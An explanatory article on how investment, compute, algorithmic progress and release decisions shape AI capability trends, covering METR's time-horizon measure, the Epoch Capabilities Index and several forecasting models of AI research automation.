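# How AI capability growth depends on investment, research and deployment choices

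## Which human choices lie behind an AI capability trend?

An AI capability trend shows how well successive artificial intelligence systems perform, and analysts usually draw it as a line against the systems' release dates. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, these lines have climbed so regularly that forecasters extend them into the future. Each point on the line is a product that investors financed, researchers designed and managers chose to put on sale. A different decision at any of those stages would have moved the point or removed it. It is harder to tell whether it would have moved the whole line, since a rival might have released a similar system instead.

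### Compute and methods

The main material input is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building or running an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute goes into producing a particular model, which is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. The model works through a vast body of text and exercises, and the computer changes the numbers a little after each batch. Experiment compute goes into testing ideas, for instance when a team trains fifty small models to compare ways of mixing source code with prose, then discards them all. Training and experiment compute together make up R&D compute. Inference compute is what a finished model uses to run, for instance when a customer asks it to summarise a contract.

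Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given capability with less training compute. If a certain exam score took 300 units of compute last year and takes 100 this year, methods have become three times as efficient. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain. A company that doubles its training compute while its methods become three times as efficient therefore has six times the effective compute.

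Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, apply the same multiplication to the whole stock of AI chips. They estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, that investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade, and that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth in effective compute per year. Errors in the factors also multiply. Using a higher estimate of algorithmic efficiency that they cite, about sixfold a year, would double the result. The investment factor depends on annual budgets. If spending stayed flat and the other factors didn't change, growth would fall from 11.25-fold to 4.5-fold a year, and even that assumes that methods would keep improving at the same speed without a growing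 budget for experiments.

### From investors to the next round of investment

To keep compute growing at its recent rate, investors must put in exponentially more money. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), an Epoch AI newsletter, reports that the largest developers now plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits. Much of it is built by hyperscalers, the few companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet that own the biggest data centres. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for the year and reported that even this did not buy enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* records that, in June 2026, capital spending at five hyperscalers was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. After that, further growth depends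 on their reserves and on whether outsiders will lend or invest.

Whoever owns the chips must then decide how to divide them. Google can give a processor to its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, rent it to a cloud customer, or use it in another AI product. Outsiders know little about how Google splits its chips, so Epoch AI could only estimate that DeepMind's share at the end of 2025 was between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip). In a separate analysis, Epoch AI concluded that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. So if the world's supply of chips grows, the companies that set the trend may not get proportionately more.

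A developer also has to divide its chips among serving customers, running experiments and training models. Serving customers brings in revenue now, while experiments may lead to a better model next year, or to nothing. Epoch AI has broken down spending at three companies for which it found enough data. The Information reported that Anthropic's "optimistic" projection for 2025 was $4.5 billion of revenue and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which implies spending of about $9.7 billion. Revenue would thus cover less than half of spending, leaving the rest to investors who expected sales to grow.

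Researchers decide how to use the share that reaches them. According to Genewein and colleagues, most efficiency gains come from many small changes adding up rather than from a few breakthroughs, so many people make these choices. Some choices are more visible, such as OpenAI's release of o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. These were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and other developers followed with their own.

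Managers then decide whether and when to release the resulting model. Their decision determines whether and where it appears on the chart, because the charts use release dates and the testers depend on access. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the research organisation Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) keeps up to date, includes an estimate for a model only once it is public. A model that its developer keeps in-house for six months therefore appears six months late, and one that is never released does not appear at all.

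Revenue from released models helps fund the next round of development. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Companies with smaller sales have less to reinvest. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

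### METR's time horizon

One of the two most common measures of what this spending produces expresses AI capability as human working time. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. It then has an AI agent (a model with tools for acting on a computer) attempt each task six times and fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

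A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people; the model usually finishes much sooner. The model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. A main author of the original study, writing for METR, reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight.

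In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its original set of 170 tasks with a set of 228 and recalculated how many days the horizon of the leading models takes to double:

| Models released | Original tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure hardly moved, in part because METR carried over its old estimates for the earliest models. The recent trend became noticeably steeper, mainly because the tasks had changed. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. So the people who choose the tasks also have some influence on the slope. METR had actual human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and these figures predate its March 2026 correction of a mistake in its curve fitting.

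Later estimates put the doubling time at around four months. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave 4.2 months for METR's stricter 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put the doubling at "roughly every four months". That is longer than the 89 days in the table and much shorter than the seven months of the long-run trend. The estimates differ partly because analysts used different models and success rates, so they don't reliably show a change of pace during 2026.

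METR also has few tasks left that are hard enough for the newest models to fail, and its method needs failures as well as successes to locate the 50% point. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Above that length, the chart cannot show whether growth has sped up or slowed down.

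### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a score. According to Epoch AI, most benchmarks last only one to three years before the leading models score close to the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, takes the idea from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different tests. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities at once from published scores. Scores can rise at different rates even on benchmarks of equal difficulty. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs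 about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

This calculation does not use compute or release date. The index records only what models can do, not what caused it, so analysts can later compare it with spending without circular reasoning.

The scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores and their rates of change are meaningful. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found increases of about 15 points a year after April 2024 and about 8 before. Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167 in September 2026, which is a rise of about 16 points a year from GPT-5.

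These rates fit the growth in METR's time horizon rather well, although the two measures use different methods. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon, so 15 points a year would mean three doublings, or one every four months. The correspondence is loose and may not have held since.

High scores can overstate a model's ability, because developers can tune their products to popular benchmarks. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a trial of six models on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models in its index. Small gaps between leading models also mean little. In Epoch AI's table, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, each with an uncertainty of about three points either way.

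### Three ways to forecast

The simplest forecast extends the curve. METR's January table gives 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Reaching 167 hours, a month of human work, would take about five more doublings. That would happen in the summer of 2028 at the long-run pace, or in February 2027 at the pace since 2024, so the forecast depends heavily on which years are fitted. Because the method uses no theory of why the curve rises, it can't be used to predict what would happen if investors lost patience or a government limited training.

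Other forecasters model the inputs. *AI in 2030*, a report by Epoch AI that Google DeepMind commissioned, first estimates how much compute, electrical power and data developers would need to keep progress on trend until 2030. Epoch AI concluded that developers could probably overcome the bottlenecks, then estimated performance in fields such as software engineering and molecular biology. Its forecast is therefore conditional on the inputs arriving. More detailed models add equations for how research effort turns into better methods, though this detail does not guarantee precision. In the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, one parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. According to the METR author, changing it can move the arrival of the "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, from 2028 to 2050,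 and there is little data for setting it.

Scenarios describe several possible futures instead of projecting a single trend line. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to something far beyond it, including continued scaling and a change of technical paradigm, and the frictions that could slow each one. They also allow that AI may turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. A scenario can include a policy change or scientific surprise that does not appear in past data. However, it does not show how likely that event is, and readers can easily mistake a vivid story for a probable one.

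### Autonomous or directed

People who study these trends disagree about how much anyone steers them. Some see a process with its own momentum. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, and Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 times that the ECI record has passed from one laboratory to another since GPT-4, so no single company looks indispensable. Others think people direct the trend, because bigger budgets account for the largest share of the growth in compute, and the ECI began to climb faster at about the time developers turned to reasoning models. Still others think companies or governments could change the pace together but not alone, and the 12 changes of leader fit that view equally well. Data on past growth cannot settle the disagreement, because it depends on what would have happened if a leading actor had chosen differently.

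The word "autonomous" is confusing here because it has two meanings. In arguments about technology and society, autonomous progress is progress that society cannot steer. In AI research, the phrase suggests progress made by AI systems themselves, which run the experiments and write the code that produce their successors. Either can occur without the other. Human researchers in fierce commercial rivalry might produce progress that nobody can steer, without any help from AI. A laboratory whose AI systems did all the research would still need chips and electricity, and the people who supply them could stop. Genewein and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI-run research could feed on itself and accelerate, but they also recommend tracking how far such automation has gone, partly because this might help people steer it. Their recommendation implies that progress made by machines is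 not, by definition, beyond human control.

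## How does a model turn compute and research effort into a capability forecast?

Forecasting how a smaller budget would change the date of a milestone requires equations that link compute to better methods, and link both to the finished AI's capabilities. The simplest published version has two equations and makes one strong assumption about research. More complex versions relax that assumption but need many more estimates, most of which are guesses.

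### Two equations

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start by assuming that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute:

Y = F(AC)

Y is the 50% time horizon in minutes, C is training compute in FLOP and A is the multiplier for algorithmic progress, so AC is effective compute. At this stage, F can be any smooth function that turns effective compute into a time horizon.

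The second equation describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises, ∝ means "is proportional to", and E is experiment compute. The economist Charles Jones used this form in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth, and it is known as an ideas production function. The exponent λ is the return on extra experiments. If λ is 1, doubling experiment compute doubles the speed of improvement; if λ is 0.5, it adds only about 41%. The exponent β expresses how much harder new ideas become to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

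growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

If β is 1, the same experiments yield half the percentage gain once methods are twice as good. A laboratory must therefore keep enlarging its experiments to improve its methods by the same percentage each year.

If experiment compute (E) grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A, the level of methods, settles at λ/β times that rate, where A^β and E^λ grow equally fast. Improvement slows if A^β is growing faster than E^λ and speeds up if it is growing more slowly. For a laboratory whose experiment compute grows fourfold a year, methods end up improving fourfold a year if λ/β = 1 and twofold if λ/β = 0.5. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that while compute grows as fast as it does now, half of any gap from this steady state closes within months, so they ignore the transition.

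The growth rate of the time horizon is then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of R&D compute, C and E grow at the same rate as the total, and the equation becomes

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Nothing so far rules out γ changing as models get larger. Whitfill and colleagues turn to the historical record, in which the time horizon and compute each grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025. This means γ must have been constant over that period, which makes F a power law (Y is proportional to AC raised to the power γ). They estimate γ at about 0.454, so ten times as much training compute would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long if methods stayed the same.

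If the power law continues to hold, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of R&D compute. If a company's stock of chips stays constant, however large it is, the growth rate of its time horizon therefore falls to zero in the long run.

### The assumption about research labour

The strict proportionality depends mainly on the second equation's assumption that experiment compute is the only input to research. Under this assumption, doubling the number of researchers, or replacing them with AI systems that work around the clock, has no effect. Whitfill and colleagues argue that this is plausible if researchers have more ideas than they have the chips to test, and acknowledge that they also chose it because it simplifies the algebra. The assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without extra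 compute. The forecasts therefore hold only until such a process begins, if it ever does.

The historical record isn't enough to show whether the assumption is right, because any two quantities that both grow steadily will look proportional, and the number of AI researchers also grew over the same years. The claim that slower compute growth would *cause* slower horizon growth comes from the model's equations, not from the data.

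A horizon of 5 hours that doubles every 7 months reaches 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, after five doublings (10, 20, 40, 80, 160), or 35 months. Under the simple model, if the growth rate of compute halves, each doubling takes 14 months and reaching 160 hours takes 70 months.

Now let researchers matter. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues replace E with a mix of compute and labour, E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is the number of researchers and α is the weight on labour. The growth of the horizon becomes proportional to

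(1 + (λ/β)(1−α)) × growth of compute + (λ/β)α × growth of labour

If λ/β = 1, α = 0.5, and compute and labour both grow at a rate of 1, compute contributes 1.5 to the pace of progress and labour contributes 0.5, for a total of 2. Halving only the growth of compute reduces the total to 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, or 62.5% of the original pace. The climb from 5 to 160 hours then takes 56 months rather than 35. It would take 70 months if the growth of labour were halved too.

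That example overstates labour's contribution because it lets the research staff grow as fast as the chips. OpenAI's headcount has grown only about 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute. Whitfill and colleagues use that figure, with λ/β of about 0.95 and a labour weight of about 0.67, and find that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because labour, despite its large weight, contributes little growth. Investors who cut back on chips would probably also cut hiring, which would bring the result closer to 50%. The result would change much more if AI systems did the research, because "labour" could then grow as fast as the compute that runs it.

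### What happens when compute stops growing

If compute stops growing, progress slows gradually. The laboratory can still run as many experiments as before, and they still produce improvements, but each doubling of efficiency takes more experiments than the last. The zero growth given by the steady-state formula is the rate that progress approaches over time.

With β = 1 and constant experiment compute, A rises by the same absolute amount each year. If methods take one year to become twice as efficient, they need two more years to reach four times and another four to reach eight. Percentage growth falls towards zero but never reaches it. The time horizon grows even more slowly, because γ is below 1 and training compute no longer adds anything. After three years, methods would be four times as efficient, but the horizon would be only about 1.9 times as long.

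*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses different equations and reaches a different answer. It models the period between the Automated Coder and an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The pace of progress equals research productivity times the square root of research compute, so quadrupling the compute doubles the pace. Productivity rises with capability and is ten times higher at the end of the period than at the start. In this model, progress would still speed up with constant compute, because AI researchers would keep improving. The two models differ on whether AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder, which matters a great deal for attempts to slow AI by limiting chips.

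### Testing the power law

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their model, the assumption that γ is constant. To isolate the effect of compute, they used two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes, built with the same methods but different amounts of compute. If γ is constant, a plot of time horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, should show a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

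They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores. This gave them 30 data points. They allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level but fitted one slope to them all. That slope accounted for 90.6% of the remaining variation.

The lines levelled off at the top, where the largest models did worse than a constant γ implies. This may be because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of text to model size varied between them. That ratio has probably varied less among the models on METR's chart. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for the changing ratio by replacing each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training error. This raised R² to 0.949, but some of the levelling remained.

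The fit supports the theory only modestly. It covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two model families, and other theories also predict a constant γ. Both families date from 2024, before reasoning training became standard, so the test provides little evidence about whether the theory holds for the kind of training used in the newest models.

The levelling also affects the forecast more than the high R² suggests. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute rises, R² improves to 0.972, and the compute slowdown they expect delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. If returns to compute do diminish, their main forecasts understate the delay.

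### The forecasts, and whether 2026 has overtaken them

Whitfill and colleagues forecast by dividing past horizon growth by past compute growth and multiplying the result by expected compute growth. They use only OpenAI, because it has the longest record. They reconstruct its past spending from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then convert dollars into FLOP, which involves some guesswork about which chips it used. For future spending, they use OpenAI's own projection to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. Under that projection, compute grows at its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly.

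Under simple extrapolation, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2029. The slowdown would delay this to 2033. At 80% reliability, it would delay the same milestone by seven years. The stricter standard matters in practice because some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more (METR, 2026).

Harder milestones are delayed more because they fall further into the slow period. Suppose compute growth halves at the start of 2028. A milestone due in December 2027 arrives on time. After that, progress takes twice as long, so a milestone due one year into the slowdown arrives one year late, and one due four years in arrives four years late.

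Since then the time horizon has grown faster than the forecast assumed, doubling about every four months rather than every seven. METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If it kept doubling every four months from there, it would reach one month of work around July 2027. That is before the projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown would no longer delay this milestone by four years, though it would still delay more distant ones.

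The theory also has trouble explaining the faster pace. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, shortening the doubling time from seven months to four requires compute's exponential growth rate to rise by three quarters, which would turn fourfold growth a year into about elevenfold. Spending on compute has grown three- to fourfold a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and falling prices perhaps increase the amount of compute by another half, but the total is still well below elevenfold. Something other than total R&D compute probably contributed.

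Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggested a possible explanation for the faster trend in December 2025. From 2024 developers rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Reinforcement learning started small, so developers could increase its compute much faster than total training compute. Once it makes up most of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does. Kokotajlo expected the trend to start falling back towards its long-run average around then, but the fall had not begun by April 2026.

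Larger compute plans at OpenAI would change only an input to the model and delay the slowdown. Users can enter their own compute path in a web tool that accompanies the paper. Construction can also lag behind plans, since Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years to build. The dates of 2029 and 2033 now look too late if the recent pace holds. The mechanism behind them has lost some support, because the ratio between horizon growth and compute growth seems less stable than it did in 2025.

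### Earlier models and the choice of a target

Whitfill and colleagues forecast a time horizon and leave readers to interpret it. Other modellers forecast when AI will be able to do all work of a given kind. They need the same growth equations, plus an estimate of how much effective compute that ability requires.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes several forerunners of this approach. In her 2020 "biological anchors" report, Ajeya Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train an equivalent system, allowing for methods to improve over time. Her median date for AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

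Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept the brain-based target and added a feedback loop. As AI takes over research tasks, research gets more labour and methods improve faster. Davidson divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute must grow to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Epoch AI's GATE works in a similar way and also models how AI changes the wider economy, which in turn affects investment in AI.

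With Davidson's original settings, his model forecast human-level AI in 2040. Compute and methods then improved faster than he had expected, and entering the newer figures moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. His equations stayed the same, so the new inputs account for the whole shift of about a decade. GATE's median settings give 2034.

### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

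Kokotajlo and colleagues use benchmark trends instead of the brain as their reference point. In the December 2025 version of their AI Futures Model, they extrapolate METR's time horizon to the length they think an Automated Coder needs and find the effective compute at that point. The model then simulates progress in three stages, using the same formulas throughout.

The model starts with the automation of coding. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Doing more of one task barely makes up for doing less of another, so the tasks still left to humans limit how fast the whole job gets done. Adding coders in parallel also has diminishing returns, so a hundred times as much coding labour speeds up the work only about tenfold. The model then combines the resulting coding labour with experiment compute to calculate how many experiments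 the laboratory completes.

In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets about 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. Research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments. The stage ends with a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which matches the best human's taste and can do all AI research without people.

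In the third stage, AI systems improve their successors by themselves. Research effort feeds into an ideas production function of the same form as the one Whitfill and colleagues use. Better methods raise effective compute, which improves the AI's research taste and coding ability, which raises research effort again. This loop keeps accelerating only if research taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. In the simulations, outcomes range from a jump to superintelligence within months to a loop that stalls until more chips arrive.

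The model differs from the simpler one mainly in how much it values labour when chips are scarce. In the equations of Whitfill and colleagues, unlimited free programmers would add nothing. The AI Futures Project is very uncertain about this effect, with a 90% range from a twofold to a 201-fold increase in research speed.

By contrast, the same group's earlier model, used for its *AI 2027* scenario, included only labour as an input to software progress and left out experiment compute. Adding experiment compute made the forecast date for a superhuman coder about a year later. Accounting properly for diminishing returns, together with lower estimates of how much early AI systems help, added about two more years. These corrections influenced the forecasters more than any new evidence about AI during those months.

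### When each doubling gets easier or harder

The parameter that makes each doubling of the time horizon easier or harder than the last can outweigh all this detail. The following figures are a simple illustration, assuming that effective compute grows steadily and that the first doubling takes four months:

| Each doubling takes | Ten doublings | Sixteen doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 26 months | 33 months |
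| the same time | 40 months | 64 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 64 months | 144 months |

Starting from 5 hours, ten doublings give about two and a half working years, and sixteen give about 160 working years. In the top row, even infinitely many doublings would take no more than 40 months.

Kokotajlo and colleagues favour the accelerating version. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people on coding tasks of any length, so its time horizon will become infinite, whereas a curve with a constant doubling time gives a finite horizon at every date. This is a reasonable argument about where the curve ends up, but it doesn't show that the bend begins soon or is visible now. The recent steepening doesn't confirm it either, because, as Kokotajlo noted, other benchmarks sped up at the same time, and nobody expects those to follow such a curve.

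With his other settings unchanged, assuming a constant doubling time delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, the forecast was 2030.

The required horizon is just as hard to judge. In December 2025 Kokotajlo estimated it at three years of human work at 80% reliability, while his co-author Eli Lifland estimated around 125 years. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo cut his estimate to one year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), this change and shorter estimates of the doubling time moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Nobody has observed how long a horizon full automation needs, so more revisions of this size are likely.

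### Replacing the time horizon

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters had switched to a different main measure. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't make engineers faster, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1.

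Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028, counting from August 2026.

The starting value is in dispute. A METR experiment found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees reported an average of 4 in an internal survey, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The same calculation gives 33 months with a starting value of 1.2 and 13 months with a starting value of 4. Choosing between these values shifts the date by less than two years, whereas changing the difficulty parameter can shift it by more than twenty years.

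Extrapolations from uplift, revenue and the time horizon gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the settings for all three and acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards the dates they already believed.

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa, who worked on METR's original time-horizon study, removed the time horizon and cut the number of parameters from 33 to eight. The model keeps the ideas production function and lets people concentrate on the tasks AI cannot yet do. When AI has automated half of research, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and when it has automated 90%, each gets ten times as many. Kwa assumes that AI never automates everything and that methods currently improve fivefold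 a year. In his median simulation, AI does more than 99% of AI research in 2032.

Labour's share of the research input barely changes Kwa's forecast date because automation multiplies labour while compute also grows quickly. The share would matter much more if compute growth slowed. Kwa puts it between 0.12 and 0.35, while Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.67 for OpenAI. If the higher figure is right, fast-growing AI labour could make up for much more of a chip shortage.

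All these dates depend on how fast the modeller assumes compute will grow. Kwa assumes that it will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. He expects any reasonable model to put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. The AI Futures Project had been less clear about whether its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its supporting documents implied that they did, while some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. Since August it has defined its forecasts as dates for a world in which AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

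## How much past progress came from more compute, and how much from better methods?

Every forecasting model described so far needs a figure for how fast methods improve. Nobody can observe that rate directly, so researchers infer it from how much less training compute newer systems need to match older ones. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from about threefold to sixtyfold, partly because the data are poor and partly because the estimates compare different things.

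### What the estimates compare

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 test results showing how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the words in two standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), which is roughly a threefold drop each year. This estimate covers only pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

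Ho and a different group of co-authors returned to the question in December 2025, using benchmark scores instead of text prediction. Their paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumes that

C = k × log(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, b is the quality of its methods and k is what extra compute is worth. They estimated k by comparing models within three generations of Meta's Llama, much as Whitfill and colleagues did for time horizons. The average was 0.168. At the frontier, better methods raised capability by 0.297 a year, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. To gain 0.297 from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much of it. That is the source of the sixfold figure.

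A lower k means that extra compute has less effect, so the calculation attributes more of the progress to methods. Using k from Llama 2 alone gives fourfold progress a year, while using k from Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Statistical error widens the range to between 1 (no progress) and 50.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The paper examines how quickly others can reproduce a capability after someone first reaches it. It tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach each of a series of average scores on ten benchmarks, from 2023 to 2025. For the median score level, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average across levels gives a factor of about 60. For example, Alibaba's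 Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute.

Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows the goal is attainable and can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. So the sixtyfold figure is useful for forecasting how fast a capability spreads, but not how fast the leaders advance. The figure is also uncertain, because the yearly gain at individual score levels ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold and, as one critic pointed out, newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks. The author's own overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

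The threefold estimate by Ho and colleagues assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, although some clearly had better ones. Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that Parker Whitfill had shown this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower. Ho's best guess is now about tenfold a year, including post-training (everything after pretraining), with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

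The estimated split between compute and methods also depends on the performance target researchers choose. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes this problem for image recognition. An easy target makes methods look unimportant, because early systems could have reached it with a little more compute. With a hard target, methods appear to account for nearly all the progress, because early systems might have needed an absurd amount of compute to reach it.

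Subject to those warnings, the estimates give a rough split between compute and methods. Between 2012 and 2023, training compute grew by about seven powers of ten, while Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a 22,000-fold efficiency gain, or 4.3 powers of ten. Effective compute is the product of the two, so the fair comparison is in powers of ten, and better methods account for just under 40% of its growth. On the newer data, better methods account for about 0.3 of the 0.55 that frontier capability gained each year, or slightly more than half. Given the uncertainty in k, that share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine tenths.

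### Why the shares do not show what would have happened

Compute, research staff and the stock of ideas all grew over the same years, and each made the others more productive. Better methods led to products that attracted investment in more chips, and the chips let researchers test more methods. The 40% therefore doesn't measure how much progress would have remained if compute had stopped growing.

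Comparing models within one Llama generation avoids part of this difficulty, because it shows what more compute does when the methods stay the same. But it can't show how many of those methods researchers would have discovered with fewer chips, and discovering methods takes a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to serving customers or final training runs. Some of those experiments have to be large. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

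A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that if the price of computation had never fallen, most of the clever innovations would not have happened, because researchers could not have afforded the trial and error behind them. The commenter offers no measurement to support this. Testing it directly would mean repeating the 2010s with the same researchers and a fixed supply of chips, which nobody can do.

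### Methods that pay off only at scale

Experiments can test whether old and new methods differ by the same factor at every size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started with a small modern transformer, the design behind today's language models. They removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the weakened model needed to reach the same error. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the move from the previous design, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate results. Published estimates for changes they didn't test add less than another factor of ten, so the total is below 100, far less than 22,000.

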